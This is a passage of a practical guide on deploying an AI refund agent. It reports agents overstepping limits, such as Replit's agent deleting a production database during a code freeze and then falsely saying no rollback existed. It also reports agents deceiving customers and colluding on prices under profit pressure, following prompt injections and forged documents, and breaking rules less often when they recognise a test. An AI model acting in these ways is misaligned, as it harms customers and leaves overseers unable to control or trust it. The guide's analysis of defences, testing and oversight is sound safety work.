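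The missing seven points mostly reflect a lack of flexibility, which the retailer would notice with customers whose requests don't fit the form. For example, a customer might write that her kettle is cracked but that she would be happy with a new lid. If 10% of cases were like this, 2,000 a month would go to staff.

A company will usually want both kinds of defence, because filters and training reduce the number of incidents and separation limits the damage from each. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks a month, about two would succeed at a success rate of 0.2%. If separation confines each to a refund on the attacker's own order, the $200 limit keeps the monthly loss to about $400. Without separation, those two attacks might expose every customer's payment records.

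Saved notes can undo this arrangement. If the agent writes a planted instruction into its memory, the text for an innocent customer's later case may include that instruction from the start. OpenAI calls this memory poisoning. The retailer can prevent most of it by limiting the memory to fixed fields, such as preferred language, and storing no sentences from customers.

### Agents that negotiate and buy

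Separation protects much less against persuasion, because the agent has to consider the other side's arguments to do its job. The UK shop assistant that raised its discount to 80% after an hour of conversation may have negotiated poorly without mistaking the customer for someone with authority over it.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025) reports a Microsoft study of agents on both sides of a sale in a simulated market. Agents for 100 customers searched for restaurants or home repairs, exchanged messages with agents for 300 businesses, compared offers and paid. The customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, and replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

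The researchers then had some businesses cheat by inventing awards or popularity, and others by trying prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two small open models sent every payment to the cheating business when it used injection, and the two small models also paid it more when it used ordinary sales tricks. These are 2025 models in an artificial market, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent bought today would behave. But the preference for the first offer appeared even when no business cheated. A company using a purchasing agent could have its harness collect, say, five offers before the model sees any, and have code compare the prices.

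An Anthropic agent did worse with a real shop, a vending machine that *The Wall Street Journal* let it run in its newsroom in December 2025. The journalists talked it into giving away its stock, partly with forged documents from an invented board meeting, and the machine lost hundreds of dollars. Forging documents is similar to prompt injection, because the forger claims authority they don't have. But the agent would also have needed to doubt ordinary claims of fact, and it had no independent record of who was on the board. Training an agent to doubt such claims is harder than training it to resist injection, and false claims are also harder to filter out.

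The refund agent does have independent records to check claims against. It can compare "my parcel never came" with the carrier's delivery scan, and "you promised me $100" with the earlier messages. The retailer should have the harness fetch these records for every claim above some small amount, rather than rely on the model to flag suspicious claims.

Software on the customer's side can also repeat a request many times with little effort. If the refund agent grants an undeserved request 2% of the time, a customer's agent that opens 50 separate conversations has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A human clerk would recognise the caller by the third attempt. The harness should therefore show the refund agent every earlier request and refusal on the same order, and send the case to a person after a second refusal.

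Agents may also accept direction from other agents. In one test described in OpenAI's Astra card, an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board whose posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed its instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's results don't predict how often it would happen at a company. They do suggest that messages from a supplier's agent deserve no more trust than email from a stranger.

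### When the agent works on the customer

In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported that their systems persuaded people better than debate champions did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more relevant to a company than most persuasion research, which measures only what people say they believe.

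An agent may persuade someone by giving good reasons, which isn't manipulation, but earlier work suggests the two can be hard to separate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a Stanford study, found something similar in sales. The researchers had models write sales pitches for products, let simulated customers choose between the pitches, and then trained the models on the winners. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, even though the models had been told to stay truthful. The training rewarded only sales, so when a false claim sold, the training made such claims more likely. The models were small and the customers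 were simulated, so the size of the effect may be quite different with real customers.

The retailer doesn't train its model, but it can produce the same effect by selection. If the service manager tries 20 versions of the system prompt and keeps the one with the lowest refund costs, that version may explain the policy most clearly, or it may most often leave customers thinking they have no claim. The cost figures look the same in both cases. A vendor that charges per closed case has a similar incentive, because a case also closes when the customer gives up.

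Strong instructions to make money can have this effect without any training or selection. Andon Labs built a simulated vending machine business and told Claude Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model earned $8,017, well above the previous best of $5,478. But *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) also lists price collusion, deception and false claims among its behaviour when pushed to win. Andon Labs found that the model promised one customer a refund for an expired snack and then decided not to pay it.

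The retailer's agent should therefore have no revenue or savings target in its instructions, and the manager should judge it partly on refunds it wrongly refused. Each month, someone could check the policy against 200 cases in which a customer asked for money and didn't get it. Complaint figures would miss many of these cases. When choosing a model, the retailer can also look at Gray Swan's tracker, which, according to iAfrica, includes a test for manipulative "dark patterns".

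### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, and has a similar harm requirement. Both bans apply to companies that use a system as well as those that sell it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

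The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most shopping disputes. An agent that talks a customer out of a $48 refund has treated her badly, but one such loss is hardly significant. The case would be more serious if an agent learned from conversations which customers were in financial trouble and steered them into expensive credit. The Act's recitals say that harm can accumulate over time and that the company needn't have intended it. They also say that ordinary advertising that complies with the law isn't manipulation in itself.

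Consumer law has a much lower threshold and doesn't require proof of significant harm. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a statement is misleading if it is false or likely to deceive the average consumer, and is likely to lead her to make a decision about a transaction that she otherwise wouldn't make. Such decisions include whether to exercise a right under an existing contract, so a false answer about refunds qualifies.

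In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that giving a customer wrong information could be a misleading practice even if it affected only one person and the company hadn't meant to mislead him. The Hungarian cable company UPC had given a customer the wrong end date for his subscription, so he paid for longer than necessary. A retailer can't expect to avoid liability by arguing that its agent had no intentions. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can likewise act against deceptive practices without proving intent.

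Under these laws, a company can still let its agent recommend a better kettle and give true reasons for it. Statements that pressure a customer, such as "only two left" or "this offer ends tonight", are a problem because a model can easily write them even when they are false. The retailer can treat them like amounts of money in its emails and let only the harness insert stock levels and deadlines, taken from the shop's own system.

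## Why an agent that passes its tests can fail in production

The refund agent can also go wrong when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Suppose the retailer tests the agent on 300 old complaints before launch, and it handles them all correctly. Three hundred tests are too few to rule out error rates that would matter at 20,000 cases a month, and customers will send the agent things that the old complaints didn't contain.

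### Capability, reliability and safety

Capability is whether the agent can do a task, and one correct refund is enough to show it. Reliability is how consistently the agent succeeds when the task is repeated or reworded. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how much harm its failures do. One agent might wrongly refuse a refund in 1% of cases, and another might reveal a stranger's address in 1% of cases. Both succeed 99% of the time, but the second is much more dangerous.

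The main figure a vendor advertises is usually an average success rate, which is a poor measure of how consistently the agent succeeds. Suppose the agent succeeds in 95% of runs, and eight customers complain about cracked kettles from the same batch. If the runs are independent, the chance that all eight customers get the right answer is 0.95^8, or about 66%. Researchers call this pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* runs of a task succeed. The similar-looking pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of them succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is almost 100%, so the retailer should check which measure the vendor is quoting.

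An agent's runs on the same case often aren't independent, so two agents with the same overall success rate can differ in how consistently they handle a case. A retailer might test two agents that each succeed in 95% of runs. The first fails at random in 5% of runs on every kind of case, while the second fails only on orders paid for with a gift card, which make up 5% of the total, and always fails on those. If a case is picked at random and run eight times, the first agent has a 66% chance of succeeding every time and the second has a 95% chance. The retailer can also avoid all of the second agent's failures by sending gift-card orders to its staff, but it can't do the same for the first agent, which could fail on any order.

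Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score they call outcome consistency. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeeded, *p*, and calculate (2*p* − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half the runs succeed. The agent that fails at random would score 0.81, and the one that can't handle gift cards would score 1.

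The same researchers calculate safety by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. By this formula, 200 high-severity privacy errors in 20,000 cases give a score of 0.99, and so do 800 low-severity errors. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters, but their safety score is also an average. The retailer would do better to count each kind of serious error separately and decide how many it can accept.

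### What 300 successful tests prove

An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Passing all 300 therefore rules out failure rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower ones. A 1% failure rate would mean 200 failed cases a month for the refund agent. In general, the highest plausible failure rate after a run of tests without a failure is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

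| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6 |

These are upper limits, and the real rate may be far lower. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. The retailer might tolerate 200 clumsy apologies a month, but not 200 disclosures of other customers' data, and it can hardly run enough tests to rule out even a handful of those. For the worst errors, it has to rely on controls outside the model, such as the order database's check of the customer's account.

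The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of live cases. Running 30 complaints ten times each gives 300 runs but only 30 cases. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, warns against counting repeated runs as new cases. It also requires fresh cases after any change made in response to the results. If the retailer's developers see 12 failures, rewrite the system prompt and rerun the same 300 complaints, a perfect score may show only that they fixed those 12.

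### How reliable recent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, including refunds and cancellations. They divide reliability into four dimensions.

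| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Modest at best; agents chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Reworded each task five ways, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models coped with faults and new formats; many still stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Average confidence became more accurate; on GAIA, agents got no better at telling their successes from their failures |
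| Safety | Had a language model check the records for broken rules | Fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

Over 24 months, accuracy rose considerably, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt the same task.

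The overall score includes some things the retailer may not care about. If the agent checks the delivery record before the payment on Monday and after it on Tuesday, its consistency score falls, although the customer gets the same refund. But outcome consistency, which customers would notice, was also modest for the newest models. The researchers set temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as tiny rounding differences on busy servers. An agent running at a higher temperature might be even less consistent.

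Reliability needs separate attention as long as models make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with 100% accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but they point out that current models are well short of that on realistic work. Newer results support this point so far. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from summer 2026, on audits of patient records, and the best system reached the correct verdict 75.7% of the time. Each system tried each case only once, so the study can't show whether these models have become more consistent. Neither study includes GPT-6 Astra. The retailer will have to repeat its own tests on the model it intends to use.

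### Where live cases differ from tests

A high score on a public benchmark may partly reflect memorized answers. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), a working paper, argues that benchmark scores lose meaning as questions leak into training data and as models solve all but the hardest ones. The answer key can also be wrong. Earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

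The retailer's own complaints are better test material, since no model is likely to have seen them. Many companies haven't assembled such a set. Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed in 2025 had no formal benchmark and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B tests, which divide live users between two versions and compare the results. The retailer shouldn't assume that each clerk's decision was right. A second person should check the expected result for each complaint, including what the agent must not do.

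**Rare inputs.** An input that occurs once in 2,000 cases has about an 86% chance of being absent from a test set of 300. At 20,000 cases a month, it comes up about ten times. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic examples from a simulated online shop for computer parts. The paper comes from Surge AI, which sells training data and test environments. In one example, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the shop's database listed as "VortexLabs". Several models searched for the name with the space, found nothing, and told her that the shop didn't stock the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspect and searched another way.

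In other failures, the model missed an obvious inference. A customer wrote that her son had used her card without permission, that the package had arrived a few hours ago, and that she needed a refund. GPT-5 found the message but didn't recognise it as a return. Another customer identified herself by writing that the name on her account "should be set to Sarah Kim", and GPT-5 treated this as an instruction to change the name. The best model in the study, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the 150 tasks. The tasks were difficult and the models date from 2025, so the figure doesn't predict how often the refund agent would fail. Still, messages like these arrive in any customer-service inbox, and the retailer can easily add them to its tests.

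To test an agent on a whole conversation, developers often have a second language model play the customer, as τ-bench does. The simulated customer typically makes a clear request, gives the order number when asked, and replies immediately. A real customer may write "kettle broken AGAIN", ignore the question about the order number, and return two days later with a different complaint. A good agent can also fail the test if the second model departs from its role and invents a detail. A company should read a few dozen simulated conversations alongside real ones before it relies on the scores.

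An agent that handles a request correctly in testing may fail when a user words it differently. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The Gemini agents succeeded 96.9% of the time with the original wording, but 88.1% of the time when Gupta paraphrased the requests and added irrelevant details or corrections. Both models are old, but the much newer ones in the Princeton study also varied widely in how they handled rewording. The retailer can write every test complaint in five different ways and check whether the outcome changes.

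**Tool faults.** The retailer's test database always answers, but in production the payment system will sometimes be slow or refuse requests because too many have arrived at once. In Gupta's experiments, success fell to 84.0% when he combined reworded requests with tool faults. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% of runs with rate-limit refusals, after which some gave up instead of trying again. Each of these two rates comes from 80 runs, so the difference is only four runs. Gupta advises companies to expect 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but he had no production data to test this.

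The Princeton researchers found that most models handled such faults well, which suggests that this problem has shrunk. Faults that don't produce an error message may be harder to handle. If the order database returns an empty list because of a fault, the agent may tell the kettle's owner that she never bought one. The connector should distinguish "no orders found" from "the search failed". If an agent retries a refund after a timeout, the payment system's check for earlier refunds also keeps it from paying twice.

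**Long sessions.** If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and no step can repair an earlier one, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a fifty-step task about 61%. Models also perform worse when instructions are spread over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models and found that performance was 39% lower on average than when they got the same instructions all at once, mostly because results varied more from run to run. Models have improved since, so the drop may be smaller today. For the refund agent, the harness can help by putting the order, the policy and the customer's latest request at the top of the model's input before each step. It can also pass a conversation to a person after, say, 15 messages.

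Models can sometimes tell that they are in a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In experiments that OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research published the same year, models broke rules covertly less often when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test.

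Whether a model can recognise a test matters most for safety tests, since an agent that behaves better when tested will look safer than it is. A model can easily recognise test data in which the customer is called Jane Doe, the order number is 12345 and the price is exactly $100. Copies of real complaints with changed names are harder to recognise. The retailer should also check live cases by the same standard. If the agent wrongly refuses 0.5% of refunds in tests and 3% in production, the tests were a poor guide, whether or not the model recognised them.

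### The Replit database

Replit sells an agent that builds software from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, had been building an application with it for more than a week. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

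Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, and the agent wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. He recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible.

The code freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent's credential could still delete the database, and no other software checked for a freeze. Replit announced that it would automatically separate development databases from production ones and add a mode in which the agent could only plan and discuss. With separate databases, the agent's mistake would have destroyed only test data.

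Rabanser and colleagues cite the case alongside a 2025 purchase that OpenAI's Operator agent made without the required user confirmation. If a model decides when to ask for permission, the requirement to ask is only another instruction that it may fail to follow. At the retailer, the payment system should hold any refund above $200 until an employee approves it from their own account. The retailer should also test its backups before launch rather than rely on the agent's assessment of whether they work.

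### What people catch when they approve an agent's work

Companies usually deal with an unreliable agent by having a person approve its work. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of teams with deployed agents relied on people to check outputs, though only 31 teams answered that question. In several interviews, teams described agents that could only suggest actions, which an engineer then carried out.

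A reviewer can catch an error only if she has enough information and time. If her screen shows only "Refund $48, item damaged" and an approve button, she can notice an absurd amount but can't tell whether the item was damaged. She can check that if the screen also shows the customer's message, the photograph and the delivery record. Even then, she may not notice a wrongly refused refund if the system only shows her the refunds that the agent proposes to pay.

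People also tend to defer to a machine's suggestion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82% to 46%. These were specialists who knew they were in a study, so a clerk approving her 150th refund of the day will probably do no better.

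Chatrath and colleagues cite a review of 106 studies in which a person and an AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Simply requiring a human signature can therefore give false assurance.

The retailer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by having the harness add 20 invented cases with known errors to the queue each week, such as a refund for an undamaged item or a reply that promises 90 days for returns. If a reviewer approves 12 of them, she is catching 40% of errors of that kind. She should know that the company runs this check, and the software must cancel any invented refund she approves. Without the check, a rejection rate close to zero could mean either that the agent is excellent or that reviewers aren't reading the cases.

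### Choosing which cases a person reviews

Reviewing every case would cost too much, so the retailer has to choose which ones to review. Chatrath and colleagues propose READY, a method that finds the cheapest review policy that meets a target. They use "reliability" to mean the success rate of the agent and its reviewers together, not consistency over repeated runs.

1. The agent completes every case in a test set and states how confident it is in each answer.
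2. On half of the cases, the company tries out different confidence thresholds. It accepts answers above the threshold and sends the rest to a person.
3. For each threshold it estimates the combined success rate, *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*. Here *c* is the share of cases it accepts without review, *a* is the agent's success rate on those, and *h* is the success rate on cases that go to a person.
4. It picks the threshold that needs the least review while beating the target by a safety margin, which was five percentage points in the study.
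5. It fixes that threshold and applies it to the other half of the cases. The policy passes only if the success rate still meets the target at the lower end of its confidence range.

The 750 test cases were audits of patient records. One was to determine whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The target was a combined success rate of 76%.

| System | Correct without review | Cases sent to a person | Estimated success with review | Lower end of range |
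|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were about equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. GLM-5.2 appeared to need the least review, but it failed because its estimate barely cleared the target and the lower end of its range did not. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values in the whole test, so the method found no usable threshold and sent every case to a person. Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies tried with the safety margin passed on the second half of the cases, compared with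 only 46% without it.

The weak point is *h*, the share of reviewed cases that a person gets right. Nobody reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed a value of 90%. The policy for Claude Opus 5 would pass if reviewers were right at least 69% of the time, which leaves some room for error, but the policy for GPT-5.6 Luna would need at least 89%. The assumption also capped the combined success rate at 90%, and every system needed a person to review more than 90% of cases to meet a target of 85%. In practice *h* may well be lower for the cases that reach a person, because they tend to be the difficult ones.

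A target of 76% would be far too low for refunds, but the retailer can use the same arithmetic. Suppose the agent is confident in 18,000 of its monthly cases and gets 99% of them right, which leaves 180 errors. It is unsure about the other 2,000 and gets 80% right, which leaves 400. If a reviewer gets 95% of the unsure cases right, those 400 errors drop to 100. At three minutes a case and $30 an hour, the review takes 100 hours and costs $3,000 a month, or $10 for each error avoided.

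Reviewing the other 18,000 would cost another $27,000 and prevent at most 180 errors, which is at least $150 for each error prevented. If those errors are mostly $48 refunds to the wrong people, the extra review isn't worth the money. It would be worth it if even a few of them exposed customers' data, although a technical block would be cheaper. The figures also depend on the reviewer's attention. If she catches only 100 of the 400 errors in the unsure group, the cost of preventing each one rises from $10 to $30.

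Stated confidence is not a very good basis for choosing which cases to send to a person. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the systems in the study had given the correct answer higher confidence only 56% to 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. READY works with other signals too. The retailer could send a case to a person when the amount is high, when the carrier's record contradicts the customer, or when the customer complains a second time.

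Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed use a second model to score each answer. They send low-scoring answers to experts and also check a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, a company would miss the errors that the agent makes confidently.

### Shadow running and staged rollout

In a shadow run, the agent receives a copy of every live case. The harness records the refund and reply the agent would have sent, but sends neither. A clerk handles the real case as usual, and the retailer compares the clerk's response with the agent's. This solves several problems with test sets, because the cases are real, arrive in their natural proportions and include rare ones.

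Over two weeks, the refund agent would receive about 10,000 cases. If it disagreed with the clerks on 6% of them, a reviewer would have 600 cases to read, and the clerk would be wrong in some of them. The reviewer should also read a sample of the cases where the agent and clerk agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. If all 10,000 cases were checked and no serious errors were found, the highest plausible rate of serious errors would be 0.03%, or six a month. If only 900 were checked and none were found, that rate would be about ten times as high.

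A shadow run can't test everything. The customer answers the clerk's questions, not the agent's, so the comparison is only really fair for the first reply. The agent also never issues a refund, so faults in the payment connector stay hidden. To find them, the retailer has to let the agent act, starting with a small share of cases. Before that, the agent could write drafts for a clerk to approve.

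| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Propose refunds and replies that nobody sees except the reviewers | Fewer errors than the clerks make, and no serious ones |
| Drafts | Prepare refunds and replies that a clerk approves | Clerks rarely make corrections and catch most of the planted errors |
| 5% of cases | Refund up to $50 and send replies by itself | No serious error in 1,000 cases |
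| 25% of cases | Refund up to $200 | No serious error in 5,000 cases, and wrong refusals within the limit |
| All cases | The same, with continued sampling | |

These numbers are only illustrative, but the retailer should set its own before the first stage, while nobody is under pressure to call the project a success. Rabanser and colleagues likewise suggest that companies set minimum levels for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot. Even after a thousand cases without a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 60 serious errors a month at full volume, so the next stage covers only a quarter of cases. If that stage also had no serious errors, the upper limit would fall to 12 a month.

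The software should choose the 5% at random. If a manager picks simple cases, the results will look good but won't show much about the other cases. The retailer also needs to allow time for mistakes to surface. A customer may dispute a wrong refusal with her bank weeks later, and Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose mistakes became visible only through later financial losses or delays for patients. If the retailer moved to the next stage after three days without reported problems, it would miss most of these mistakes.

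Each stage also needs a condition for returning to an earlier one. The retailer might return the agent to drafts the same day if it confirms a disclosure of another customer's data, or if the refund rate doubles within an hour. Someone on duty must have the authority to order this without calling a meeting, and the retailer needs enough clerks to take over the cases.

Testing should continue after the last stage. An agent that started in September hasn't yet handled the returns that follow Christmas. The retailer may also change its policy or add a tool, and the vendor may change the model. Chatrath and colleagues tie every result to the exact combination of agent, tools and cases that produced it, and call for repeating the tests after a material change. The retailer can reuse its 300 complaints for these tests, add each new kind of failure to them, and have someone read 200 random live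 cases every month.

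## Changes to a model that keeps the same name

Suppose the refund agent passes every stage of its rollout in September, but in November it starts approving refunds for kettles that it would have refused in September. The retailer hasn't changed the refund policy, the tools or the model name in its settings. The model behind that name may have changed anyway, and if it has, the September tests were run on a different agent from the one the retailer now uses.

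### What a model name refers to

A model name is the text a harness sends to the provider to request a model. Some names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, are snapshots, which include a date and are meant to stay fixed. Others are aliases, general names that the provider can switch to a newer model. Both kinds of name refer to a configuration, which includes much more than the model's weights.

The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI introduced an alias named chat-latest in early May and had updated it three times by 6 August, according to its *Changelog* (2026). OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Google swaps the model behind its "latest" aliases with each new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. It says its stable models "usually don't change". Anthropic advised companies in its 2025 documentation to use dated versions in production, because its aliases typically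 moved to a new version within a week of its release.

A buyer can't always tell from a name whether it refers to a fixed version of a model or is an alias that updates automatically. A table in Google Cloud's documentation from early 2026 lists gemini-2.5-pro as both an automatically updated alias and the stable version it points to. Anthropic gives Claude Fable 5.1 the identifier claude-fable-5-1, with no date. The retailer should ask its vendor which exact name the harness sends, and whether the provider has promised not to change the model behind that name.

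*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives an exact condition for when a test result still refers to the system in use. A system's name is stable over a set of circumstances, such as particular dates, regions or accounts, if it leads to the same configuration in all of them. A test result is "bound" if the tested system's name is stable over all the circumstances in which people want to rely on the result, and "unbound" otherwise.

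The retailer needs the model's name to refer to the same configuration on its own account from September until the next round of tests. If the name refers to a different configuration by November, the result on the 300 complaints no longer applies to the model the retailer is using. The new configuration may handle complaints just as well, but the retailer can't infer that from the name.

Taken literally, this condition would invalidate a test result every time the provider replaced a processor. Ristea and Mavroudis avoid this by counting a name as unstable only if it leads to "materially different" configurations. That is sensible, but someone then has to find out which differences are material.

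### What a pinned snapshot leaves open

Pinning a snapshot means putting the model's dated name in the harness and leaving it there. This keeps less of the configuration constant than buyers tend to assume.

| Layer | Who usually sets it for the refund agent | Does a pinned snapshot fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model provider | Yes, if the provider keeps its promise |
| System prompt | Agent vendor and retailer | No |
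| Reasoning effort | Agent vendor, or the provider's default | Only if the harness sets it explicitly |
| Filters | Model provider, sometimes the vendor too | No |
| Routing between models or machines | Model provider or cloud host | No |
| Serving software and hardware | Model provider or cloud host | No |
| Tools and company data | Agent vendor and retailer | No |

A change to the system prompt can alter a familiar product overnight. In January 2026, OpenAI made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT more conversational without changing the model's name. The provider may not intend the change. Three times in 2025, users of xAI's Grok on the social network X got a modified system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other.

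Filters and routing can change which model answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it explained that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some sensitive topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and a customer's complaint about a kettle should rarely trigger it. Anthropic had deliberately made the filters too strict at first and planned to loosen them, so which queries went to the older model would change while the name stayed the same. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as having the same capabilities without the safety classifiers, which shows that the classifiers are separate from the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a company that calls Fable 5 through the API can choose whether a refused request goes to another Claude model.

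Changes to serving software are often harmless. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and said the weights were unchanged. In March it fixed a small bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images, and told customers that some uses might improve and that they didn't need to do anything. But the refund agent judges photographs of cracked kettles, so even an improvement could change how many it accepts, and the retailer would want to know.

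### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

The first change was to reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in the product, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after users said they would rather have the better answers and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks.

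On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it faster and cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it did so on every later turn too, so the model had less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users saw the model forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the stored copies of each conversation useless, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

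This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. But the bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

The last change came on 16 April with the new model Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no problem. When the company later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the line on 20 April.

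The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its tests didn't reproduce the problems. It has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version, run broad tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

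Companies that called the API directly were unaffected, according to Anthropic, because all three changes were in the harness. Claude Code sets the effort level, conversation history and system prompt sent with each request, while a company with its own harness controls these itself. But the changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build agents. A company using it could have had a worse agent for weeks even if it had pinned its model.

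Like the Claude Code team, the retailer's agent vendor can change the effort setting or the system prompt at any time without involving the model provider. The idle-session bug would also be easy to miss in a customer-service agent, because simulated customers typically reply immediately.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

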